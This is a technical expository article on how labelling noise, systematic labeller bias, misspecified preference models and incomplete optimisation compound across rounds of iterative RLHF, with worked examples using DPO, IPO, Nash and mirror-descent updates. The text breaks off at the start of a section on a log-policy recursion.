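# How Errors in Preference Models and Policy Updates Compound in Iterative Learning from Human Feedback

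## Learning from preferences in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) methods train a language model on comparisons between responses. A developer samples two or more responses to a prompt, has people or another model compare them, and adjusts the language model to produce responses like the preferred ones more often. Many developers repeat this in rounds, because the adjusted model writes new responses that have not been compared yet. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) mentions teams that did so weekly. Each round introduces some error, because labellers disagree and make mistakes, a model of their judgements gets some of them wrong, and the adjustment usually stops short of the best one available. The next round starts from the resulting language model.

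### One round

A *policy* is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. We write π(y) for the probability of response y, leaving the prompt out of the notation. In a simple example, the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and only three responses exist. Response A is two precise sentences on how air scatters blue light more than red. Response B adds an experiment with a torch and a glass of milky water. Response C gives the explanation as a story about a sunbeam. The initial policy produces A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

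A *round* is one cycle of sampling responses, obtaining comparisons and updating the policy. In the first round, the developer samples two responses to a prompt, A and B, from the initial policy, and a labeller picks B. The developer repeats this for many other prompts. The developer can use the comparisons to update the policy directly or to train a *preference model*, which can then judge far more pairs than people could. The update makes B more probable and A less probable, while a penalty limits how much the policy changes. The second round samples responses from the new policy. The symbol π_t denotes the policy after round t.

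The labeller here acts as the *preference oracle*, which is whatever answers the question "which response is better?" *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines the oracle by a probability P(y ≻ y′) that y is preferred to y′. Each query returns a win for y with that probability and a loss otherwise, so answers are noisy even when the oracle is exactly the right one. If 73% of people prefer B to A, more than one labeller in four will record the opposite.

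### Reward models and cyclic preferences

Most RLHF work gives every response a score of its own. A *reward model* is a preference model of this special kind: it assigns a number r(y) to each response, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose r(A) = 1, r(B) = 2 and r(C) = 0. Then B beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.73, A beats C with the same probability, and B beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves them unchanged.

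Scores force preferences into a line. If B usually beats A and A usually beats C, then B has to beat C. Populations need not behave that way, as Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show with an example that fits the three responses about the sky. One third of labellers have a firm view only on A against B, and choose B for its experiment. Another third have a firm view only on A against C, and choose A for its precision. The rest care only about B against C, and choose C because it is more fun. Everyone tosses a coin over the other pairs. No single labeller goes round in a circle, but the population does, as in rock-paper-scissors:

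| Probability that the row response wins | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

No set of scores reproduces this table. If the developer samples the three responses equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores and predicts 1/2 for every pair. Each prediction is off by 1/6, and more data will not reduce the error. Munos and colleagues also vary the group sizes slightly. A gets the highest score when the first group is slightly smaller than the others, and B does when it is slightly larger. A policy that only maximises the score would therefore switch from always producing A to always producing B.

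The fitted scores also depend on the sampling policy, which matters once training runs in rounds. With pairs from the initial policy, B scores highest because it is mostly compared with A. If the policy then shifts to 60% B and 20% each of A and C, a new fit scores C highest, even though the true probabilities P(y ≻ y′) have not changed. Munos and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be completely relearned in each round, whereas a preference model that takes both responses as input can be kept and extended with new data. They add that with limited data, the preference model's accuracy still depends on which responses people compared.

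It is less clear how cyclic real preferences are. Ye and colleagues cite evidence of intransitive human choices and note that Bradley–Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy. Noisy labels alone could limit accuracy to that level. They also trained a pairwise preference model and a Bradley–Terry reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter starting point. The pairwise model scored 94.8% on reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for the reward model, and the two were within two points of each other on chat and safety. Cycles probably did not cause the reasoning gap, since answers in mathematics and code are mostly right or wrong. Comparison may just be easier when a model processes both responses together.

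### The KL-regularised objective

A learned reward is reliable only near the responses that people compared. If the update maximises the reward alone, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The standard objective therefore includes a cost for moving away from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the initial policy:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

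The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight on the KL penalty is β > 0, so a larger β means smaller changes from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in a few lines. First put both terms under one average:

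J(π) = −β E_π[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ].

Next define the policy

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all y.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_r into the average gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its best value, zero, only when π = π_r. So the solution is π ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), where ∝ means "proportional to". The identity also implies that any other policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π‖π_r).

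With the scores 1, 2 and 0 from above, the solution for three values of β is:

| Response | π_ref | r | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 48.5% | 36.0% | 18.2% |
| B | 30% | 2 | 35.6% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 15.9% | 5.3% | 1.0% |

At β = 1, the optimal value of J is 1.33. The reference policy gets 1.10, and a policy that always produces B, the response with the highest score, gets only 0.80 because its KL penalty is so large. The formula multiplies reference probabilities, so a response with probability zero under π_ref stays at zero however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out this limit.

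### The preference game

Without scores, there is no reward to maximise, so a policy can only be better relative to another policy. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response from π is preferred to one from π′. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game in which one player picks π, the other picks π′, and the first receives P(π ≻ π′). The *Nash policy* is the one that no other policy beats. For the preferences in the table above, it produces A, B and C one third of the time each, and every opponent wins exactly half of the comparisons against it.

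*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from that ideal, as one half minus the policy's worst-case win rate. A policy that always produces A does worst against B, where it wins one third of the time, so its exploitability is 1/6. The initial mixture of 50%, 30% and 20% also does worst against B, where it wins 45% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.05. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) bounds the same quantity, which it writes as the best opponent's win rate minus one half.

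The game takes a KL penalty as well. The first player's payoff becomes

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref),

so each player pays for leaving the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one Nash policy. It satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

where P(y ≻ π) is the win rate of response y against the policy. This is the earlier closed form with a win rate in place of the reward, except that π now appears on both sides. Exploitability in the regularised game is one half minus the worst case of J. Ye and colleagues call a policy an ε-approximate Nash policy if that shortfall is at most ε.

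For the three responses and β = 0.1, the regularised Nash policy is about 37.8% A, 40.6% B and 21.7% C. B gains the most over the reference policy because it beats A, the most common response under that policy. In the game without a penalty, the regularised policy's exploitability is 0.027, about half that of the reference policy but not zero. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, object to regularised methods because of this unavoidable bias with respect to the original game. Whether the bias counts as an error depends on the target. Someone who distrusts the preference model away from the reference policy will want the target to include the penalty.

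### Three ways to carry out the update

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the closed form around, so that r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and insert this into the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown Z cancels, because only differences count. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l the loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ),

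and ordinary gradient descent can minimise it on a fixed set of comparisons. To repeat DPO, the developer draws new pairs from π_t in each round, and must decide what to do with the reference policy. A *fixed* reference keeps the target in place. Under the Bradley–Terry model the RLHF solution is then a stationary point of the repeated procedure, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, prove. A *refreshed* reference, replaced by the latest policy, changes the target. After T rounds with the same reward, exact updates yield π_0 exp(Tr/β), normalised, which is the solution of one update with the much weaker penalty β/T.

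*Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) addresses a weakness in DPO. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider two responses, where the first always wins. Bradley–Terry then needs an infinite score difference, and DPO drives the second response's probability to zero whatever the value of β. The same happens when a handful of labels all favour the first response, even if its true win rate is only 80%. IPO instead maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent μ minus the KL penalty, and this win rate cannot exceed one. Its solution is π ∝ π_ref exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β), and its loss is the squared difference between log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) and 1/(2β). In the two-response example, with π_ref and μ both uniform, IPO gives the first response a probability of 62% at β = 1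 and 99% at β = 0.1. When developers repeat IPO on pairs from the current policy, the opponent changes with the policy. Calandriello and colleagues show that the only fixed point of this process is the Nash policy of the regularised game.

*Mirror descent* takes a partial step in each round. Its *step size* η, between 0 and 1, determines how far the policy moves:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−η) · [π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/β)]^η.

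The bracket is the *best response* to π_t, the policy that does best against it in the regularised game. With η = 1, the policy moves all the way to the best response. A smaller η is equivalent to adding a penalty of strength β/η for moving away from π_t and replacing the reference penalty with its linear approximation at π_t. In the reward-based setting, r(y) replaces the win rate. A smaller step works better in the cyclic example. Starting from the reference policy with β = 0.1, a full step cuts C to 13.5%, below its 21.7% under the Nash policy. The KL divergence from the Nash policy falls from 0.034 to 0.026 after the full step, and to 0.014 after a step with η = 0.5. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains image generators, also prefers a mirror-descent variant to the plain best response because it is more stable. The method repeats this update, and *Efficient Exploration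 for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that a small enough exact step always brings the policy closer to the regularised Nash policy. Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, is similar but uses a slightly different opponent.

Symbols vary between papers. Below, β is the coefficient of the KL penalty towards the reference policy, and η is the step size just defined. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos, Calandriello and their colleagues write τ for the penalty coefficient, and Munos and colleagues use β for a mixing weight. Ye and colleagues write the coefficient as 1/η, while Xiong and colleagues write it as η. Elsewhere, β can stand for the inverse of the coefficient, so a larger β means larger changes.

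### A wrong signal and an unfinished update

A round can go wrong in two ways. The *signal* may be wrong, meaning that the rewards or win rates in the update differ from the true ones. Or the signal may be right and the *optimisation* incomplete, so that the new policy is not the one the formula prescribes. Xiong and colleagues give an identity that separates the two. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and J and Ĵ the corresponding objectives. For a trained policy π and any comparison policy π′,

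J(π′) − J(π) = ( E_π′[r − r̂] + E_π[r̂ − r] ) + ( Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) ).

The first bracket is signal error. It is zero if r̂ = r, and otherwise depends on the errors in r̂ on the two policies' responses. The second bracket cannot be positive if π maximises Ĵ exactly, so any positive value comes from imperfect optimisation.

Signal error comes from finite samples of noisy answers, from reward models that cannot represent cyclic preferences, and from movement of the policy itself. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy drifts to responses where the reward model is less reliable, and further optimisation amplifies the mistakes.

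Optimisation error is just as common, because the closed form includes a sum Z over every possible response, which no one can compute for a real language model. Xiong and colleagues assume an idealised "policy improvement oracle" that returns π_r exactly, and they approximate it with practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes many small gradient steps on sampled responses. The game-based methods have the same problem. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) describes the practical version of Nash-MD, which replaces the sum over responses with one sampled pair and the exact mirror-descent step with one gradient step.

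Both errors can occur in the same line of an algorithm. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from an exact mirror-descent update with a refreshed reference policy. They estimate each response's win rate from a few sampled opponents, which introduces signal error. They then fit the new policy by regression and replace log Z with a constant, which makes the update approximate. Their convergence theorem assumes exact win rates, the correct log Z and a policy that can represent the solution.

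When analysing many rounds mathematically, we can often treat preference-model error and policy-update error as one. Rafailov and colleagues show that any policy with the same possible responses as π_ref is the exact solution for some reward, β log(π/π_ref). In the example with β = 1, the exact solution is 36.0% A, 58.7% B and 5.3% C. If the optimiser stops at 45% A, 45% B and 10% C, J is 0.044 below its maximum. A perfect optimiser would have returned the same policy if B had scored 0.51 above A instead of 1, and C 0.59 below A instead of 1. The two errors still need different remedies, since more preference labels don't help an optimiser that stops early.

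The *per-round error* e_t is the gap in round t between the signal the update used and the correct one, and ε is a bound on its size. This bound alone doesn't determine how far off the last policy is. The error may be *bias*, which repeats from round to round, or *zero-mean noise*, which is independent each round and cancels on average. It may be small for every response, or only on average over the responses the policy produced. After a hundred rounds, the errors might have added up to a hundred times ε, or the pull towards a fixed reference policy might have erased all but the most recent ones.

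## How an error changes one policy update

An exact update multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and then normalises. If the reward for one response is 0.1 too high and the others are correct, the odds of that response are exp(0.1/β) times what they would be without the error. This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. Normalisation removes any error that is equal across all responses. The damage therefore depends on how the error differs between responses, which varies with its source. The source can be random label flips, systematic labeller error, too few comparisons, a model that cannot express the preferences, or an unfinished update.

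### Random label flips

Suppose labellers record the opposite of the intended answer with probability f, whatever the two responses are. A response that should win with probability P then wins with probability

P_f = (1 − f)P + f(1 − P), which gives P_f − ½ = (1 − 2f)(P − ½).

Flips shrink every preference probability's distance from ½ by the same factor. They never reverse a majority preference when f is below ½.

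The IPO solution and the best response in mirror descent both have a win rate in the exponent, so the exponent is linear in P. Replacing P with P_f multiplies the exponent by 1 − 2f and adds a constant, which normalisation removes. The result is exactly the policy that correct labels would give under the stronger KL penalty β/(1 − 2f).

With f = 0.2, label flips multiply every P − ½ by 1 − 2f = 0.6. For the cyclic preferences over the three sky explanations, the best response to the initial policy (50% A, 30% B, 20% C) at β = 0.1 is 39.9% A, 46.6% B and 13.5% C with correct labels. With 20% of labels flipped, it is 44.3% A, 39.7% B and 16.0% C, the same as correct labels would give at β = 0.167. Each probability moves in the same direction as with correct labels, but less far. A developer who knows f can restore the intended update by lowering the KL coefficient to β(1 − 2f) = 0.06. In the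 game without a KL penalty, flips do not change the Nash policy, because scaling every P − ½ by the same positive number leaves the best responses unchanged.

The individual flips are random, but the shrinkage they cause is a bias because it recurs in every round with the same f. There is also zero-mean noise, because a finite sample contains somewhat more or fewer flips than expected.

With a Bradley–Terry loss, score gaps shrink unevenly. The loss converts probabilities into score gaps through the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), and the log-odds of P_f are not a fixed multiple of the log-odds of P. At f = 0.2, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.57, a gap of 2 as 0.99 and a gap of 5 as 1.36. No gap can appear larger than log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones, so a single change in β cannot reproduce the effect. The recorded preferences also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry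 model. If A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 0, B appears to lead A by 0.57 and A appears to lead C by 0.57. B should therefore lead C by 1.14, but the gap computed from the labels is 0.99. Fitting the model to equally many comparisons of each pair gives gaps of 0.52, 0.52 and 1.04.

Even so, the fitted reward still ranks responses correctly, which is enough for some improvement in the policy. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a learned reward ranks all responses as the true reward does, the exact update produces a policy with a higher true reward than the reference policy. This happens because the update multiplies the probabilities of better responses by larger factors.

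### Correcting for flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove the distortion by changing the loss. Write ℓ(w, l) for the ordinary DPO loss when the recorded winner is w and the loser is l. Their robust loss is

[ (1 − f) ℓ(w, l) − f ℓ(l, w) ] / (1 − 2f).

At f = 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss on the reversed one. Suppose w is the intended winner. The data contain (w, l) with probability 1 − f and (l, w) with probability f. When we average the corrected loss over both cases, the ℓ(l, w) terms cancel and the coefficients of ℓ(w, l) add up to ((1 − f)² − f²)/(1 − 2f) = 1, so the average equals the loss on clean labels.

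The correction increases the variance of the loss. For a given pair, flips give the corrected loss a variance of f(1 − f)/(1 − 2f)² times the squared difference between ℓ(w, l) and ℓ(l, w). This multiplier is 0.44 at f = 0.2 and 6 at f = 0.4. In the guarantee that Chowdhury and colleagues prove, the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2f), so the same accuracy requires 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons. That is 2.8 times as many at f = 0.2, 25 times at f = 0.4 and 100 times at f = 0.45. The method also needs the flip rate, which the theory assumes is known but the developer has to tune in practice.

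The robust loss has another problem with small samples. It equals ℓ(w, l) − fh/(1 − 2f), where h is the scaled log-ratio gap inside the sigmoid. The second term pushes the policy towards the recorded winner with constant strength, however large h is. If a pair has only one label, the loss has no minimum, and only limits on the model or the length of training stop h from growing.

The experiments fit this account fairly well. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and IPO 0.82. The results were less favourable to robust DPO in a later paper, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), which used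 a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a trained reward model as the source of true preferences. At f = 0.3, robust DPO had an average win rate of 55%, against 49% for DPO. At f = 0.45, the two were within one point, as expected if the correction needs 100 times the data. With no added flips, robust DPO did worse than DPO, 58% against 63%.

Another common remedy, *conservative DPO*, adds the two weighted losses where robust DPO subtracts one from the other, giving (1 − f)ℓ(w, l) + fℓ(l, w). This trains the model on softened labels and can reduce overfitting. But flips have already softened the labels on average, so the two effects together multiply P − ½ by (1 − 2f)², which is 0.16 at f = 0.3. Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO in both studies, with 0.83 on the film reviews and 42% at f = 0.3.

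Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know f by using *symmetric* losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. Flips turn ℓ(z) into (1 − f)ℓ(z) + fℓ(−z) = (1 − 2f)ℓ(z) + fK, which has the same minimum. The guarantee covers the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them, so the update can still be too strong or too weak. They also allow the flip rate to depend on whether the better response is shown first or second. In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs and labellers judge those correctly, but they get half of the remaining pairs wrong. Shuffling the positions turns this into a single flip rate of 10%. Shuffling does not help if the mistakes depend on what the responses contain.

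### Systematic labeller error

Suppose labellers enjoy the sunbeam story so much that they overlook how little it explains. They overrate C by 2.5 points and judge A and B correctly. The table compares this mistake with 20% random flips, using the earlier Bradley–Terry scores and β = 1. True reward is the average of the correct scores.

| Scores used in the update | A | B | C | True reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
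| No update (reference policy) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct | 36.0% | 58.7% | 5.3% | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Fitted to labels with 20% flips | 44.5% | 45.0% | 10.6% | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| C overrated by 2.5 | 22.6% | 36.9% | 40.5% | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Random flips lower J by 0.047, about as much as the unfinished optimiser did in the earlier example. The systematic error changes the direction of the update. C's share doubles when it should fall to about a quarter of its initial value, and the policy ends up worse than before the update. More comparisons would only make the wrong scores more precise. A stronger KL penalty limits the harm, but also the gain from the correct scores.

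Even careful labellers can make such errors. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that preferences depend on what labellers believe the trained system will be able to do. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long one well away from it. A labeller who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. If training on that preference then produces an imperfect driver, the car goes over the edge. They simplify this to a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that leads to either a win or an equally large loss. The risky action is better only if the trained policy loses less than half the time, so a wrong belief about the probability of losing can reverse the label.

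In this theory, the ideal belief is the one whose labels lead to the best policy after training, which need not be the belief that the system will act optimally. Dandekar and colleagues bound the policy's loss of return by how much the labeller's belief differs from the ideal one. In their human study, telling participants different things about the system's abilities shifted their preferences by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that developers can reduce the error through better instructions, which they could not do if it were random. The error can also change from round to round as the system's abilities change.

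### Limited data and limited models

Even with perfect labellers, some error remains, because the developer fits a limited model to a limited number of comparisons. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error into three parts for a DPO-type method. *Approximation error* is the distance between the target and the best policy in the model class. *Statistical error* comes from having only N comparisons. It falls as 1/√N and is the only part that extra labels reduce. *Optimisation error* is the distance between the best policy in the class and the one training returned.

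Zhang and colleagues bound a preference model's average squared error by 2 log(|F|/δ)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, |F| is the number of candidate models, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. They measure the error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound on the typical error. The bound assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right, and it covers only pairs like those in the data.

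A separate preference model may also learn faster than DPO, which uses the policy itself as the preference model, because it only has to output one score, while a policy built on the same network has to assign probabilities over the whole vocabulary. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, the policy could memorise all of them, while the separate model's accuracy stayed at chance. They therefore train a policy on a mixture of the original labels and the separate model's probabilities. The mixture lowers variance but adds a bias proportional to the separate model's error, so in their theory whether it helps depends on how accurate that model is. It did help in their tests, with a win rate of 60% at f = 0.3. Iterative DPO did not see the same benefit at f = 0.45. It used a preference model trained on the flipped labels to judge new responses, and its win rate fell from 19% after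 the first round to 11% after the third.

Estimating rewards takes more data than estimating preference probabilities. The DPO guarantee cited in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains a factor of exp(4R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward. This factor is 55 for R_max = 1 and 2,981 for R_max = 2. It arises because the sigmoid flattens at large score gaps. The better response wins 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so it takes very many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. Viano and colleagues add ratings of how much better the winner is. They prove that accurate ratings remove the exponential factor and that the gain remains when the ratings are somewhat inaccurate.

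A preference model is *misspecified* when no member of its model class is right, as when a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to cyclic preferences. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two cases. Either the preferences do not follow from reward differences through the assumed formula, or they do but the reward model is too simple to represent the reward. In both cases, even unlimited data yield only the best fit within the class. Their remedy, *variance-reduced preference optimisation*, first trains a richer auxiliary preference model. It then adjusts the training loss by subtracting the loss the auxiliary model predicts on the labelled pairs and adding the loss it predicts on fresh pairs from the reference policy. If the labelled pairs also come from that policy, the two terms cancel on average.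 If the auxiliary model is also accurate, they remove much of the noise that comes from which pairs were sampled. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 77–81% of the resulting responses beat those of baseline methods. But the method targets the same best fit as ordinary training, so it reduces only the statistical error, not the approximation error.

Yang and colleagues point out that the optimal regularised policy can favour the worse of two responses if the reference policy favours it strongly enough, as with A and B at β = 5 in the earlier example. A policy that prefers the worse response is therefore not necessarily in error. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives in such cases. That seems too strong if labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities and data are unlimited, because the DPO loss still has its minimum at the RLHF solution. Their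 warning is more convincing for finite data, where the loss can fall steadily while the policy continues to prefer the worse response.

### How much one round can lose

Let Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error in the learned reward, and suppose that it lies between −ε and ε for every response. Let π* be the exact solution for the true reward r and π̂ the one for r̂. The identity from the previous section gives the loss in the regularised objective:

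J(π*) − J(π̂) = β KL(π̂‖π*).

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) extends the identity to tasks with several steps, where the divergences at each step add up.

Because π̂ is optimal for r̂, the loss is at most E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r]. Each term is at most ε, so the loss is at most 2ε for any β.

A second bound follows from changing the reward gradually. For s between 0 and 1, let q_s be the exact solution for the reward r + sΔ, with normalising constant Z_s. Then q_0 = π* and q_1 = π̂. Taking the logarithm of their ratio gives

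β KL(π̂‖π*) = E_{q_1}[Δ] − β log(Z_1/Z_0).

The derivative of β log Z_s with respect to s is E_{q_s}[Δ], so the last term is the average of E_{q_s}[Δ] along the path from s = 0 to s = 1. The derivative of E_{q_s}[Δ] is in turn Var_{q_s}(Δ)/β. Integrating once more gives

β KL(π̂‖π*) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ s · Var_{q_s}(Δ) ds.

A quantity between −ε and ε has a variance of at most ε², and the integral of s from 0 to 1 is ½, so the loss is at most ε²/(2β). In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related bound in terms of the mean squared error. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same interpolation between two rewards.

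Combining the two bounds, one round loses at most the smaller of 2ε and ε²/(2β). For ε = 0.05:

| KL coefficient | 2ε | ε²/(2β) | Loss at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |

The quadratic bound is the smaller one whenever ε is below 4β. In that range, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter.

With a KL penalty, the policy changes smoothly with the scores, so a small error causes only a second-order loss. J is flat near its maximum, so a small move away from π* lowers it very little. An error of size ε moves log-probabilities by roughly ε/β, and J falls by about β times the square of that move, or ε²/β. Without a penalty, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest score. If the true rewards of two responses differ by slightly less than 2ε, errors of ε in opposite directions can reverse their ranking,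 and the loss jumps from zero to almost 2ε. The policy behaves in nearly the same way when β is very small.

A quadratic bound also changes how much data a round needs. The squared reward error typically falls as 1/n, so the loss does too, whereas the older analyses that Zhao and colleagues review gave a rate of 1/√n. Cutting the loss to a tenth then takes ten times the data instead of a hundred. Zhao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for small target losses. Their algorithm collects a first batch from the reference policy and a second from an intermediate policy, so that the data resemble what the final policy will produce. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also obtains a 1/n rate, but the exponential factor exp(4R_max) remains. Noisy labels may delay the 1/n rate. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000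 labels. The predicted scaling trend persisted with a slightly looser fit, though averaging out the noise probably takes more samples.

The second-order bound applies to J, which includes the KL penalty. The true reward alone can change in proportion to ε. In the example with 20% flips, the true reward falls by 0.19, from 1.53 to 1.34, but the KL penalty also falls by 0.14 because the policy stays closer to the reference.

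The same caution applies to an optimiser that stops early. If the signal is correct and the policy falls short of the maximum of J by D, its KL divergence from the optimum is exactly D/β. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the square root of the KL divergence, limits the difference in average reward to √(D/(2β)). At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.001 allows a difference in average reward of up to about 0.07. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) proves a square-root bound of this kind for each round of its method when β is at least 2. If the signal is also wrong, the loss in the true objective is at most 2ε plus the optimiser's shortfall in the learned objective.

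### Which error to measure

The worst-case error ε gives the simplest guarantee, but nobody can check it over every possible response, and it includes errors that don't affect the update. If a reward model scores every response 0.3 too high, ε is 0.3, but the update is still exact. Adding a constant to the error doesn't change its *span*, which is its largest value minus its smallest. The derivation above gives a bound of span²/(8β), because a quantity that varies within an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4.

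In the cyclic example with 20% flips, the win rates are off by +0.007 for A, −0.020 for B and +0.013 for C. With β = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.0020 using the worst-case error and 0.0014 using the span. The actual loss is 0.0010.

Mean squared error is closer to what training controls. Viano and colleagues apply it to reward differences between sampled responses, which removes constant shifts, as the span does. Yang and colleagues average their optimisation error over the training pairs so that a few difficult pairs can have larger errors. However, any average depends on the distribution it is taken over. The exact formula for the loss uses the variance under the policies between π* and π̂, and an error that is small on the sampled responses can be large under those policies.

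Benchmarks for reward models mostly report *accuracy*, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone does not predict how well a reward model trains a policy. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are, which matters for policy-gradient methods such as PPO. They measure this spread by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over responses from the current policy. If the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and training is slow. They prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

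Dividing the correct scores 1, 2 and 0 by 100 leaves accuracy at 100%, but cuts the variance by a factor of 10,000 and raises this lower bound on training time about 22-fold. Even an exact update at β = 1 then increases the true reward only from 1.10 to 1.105. A model that scores A, B and C as 0, 2 and 1 misranks one of the three pairs, yet its exact update reaches a true reward of 1.51, close to the 1.53 from the correct scores. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes progress arbitrarily slow, while an almost completely inaccurate one allows fast progress. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. In some of them, a learned reward with higher variance trained the policy better than the true reward did.

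A developer could fix the example above by multiplying all scores by 100, but that does not help if the reward model's scores differ only for responses that the policy rarely gives. Accuracy still matters, because a reward model with high variance and wrong rankings moves the policy quickly in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues also prove that the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. A reward model that worked well for training the initial policy may therefore work poorly for a later one, even if its accuracy has not changed.

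## How errors carry over from one round to the next

The second round starts from a policy that already contains the first round's error. Whether that error lasts depends mainly on which policy the KL penalty pulls toward. If it pulls toward a fixed reference policy, old errors fade. Without a fixed reference, every error stays in the policy, along with everything it has learned correctly. When the feedback signal also depends on the policy, an error in one round changes what the next round measures.

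### The log-policy recursion

Suppose each update pays two penalties, one of strength β for moving away from the fixed reference policy and one of strength β/η for moving away from the previous policy. Let g_t(y) be the correct signal for response y in round t, which is either its reward or its win rate, and let e_t(y) be the error in it. The new policy maximises

E_π[g_t(y) + e_t(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (β/η) KL(π‖π_t).

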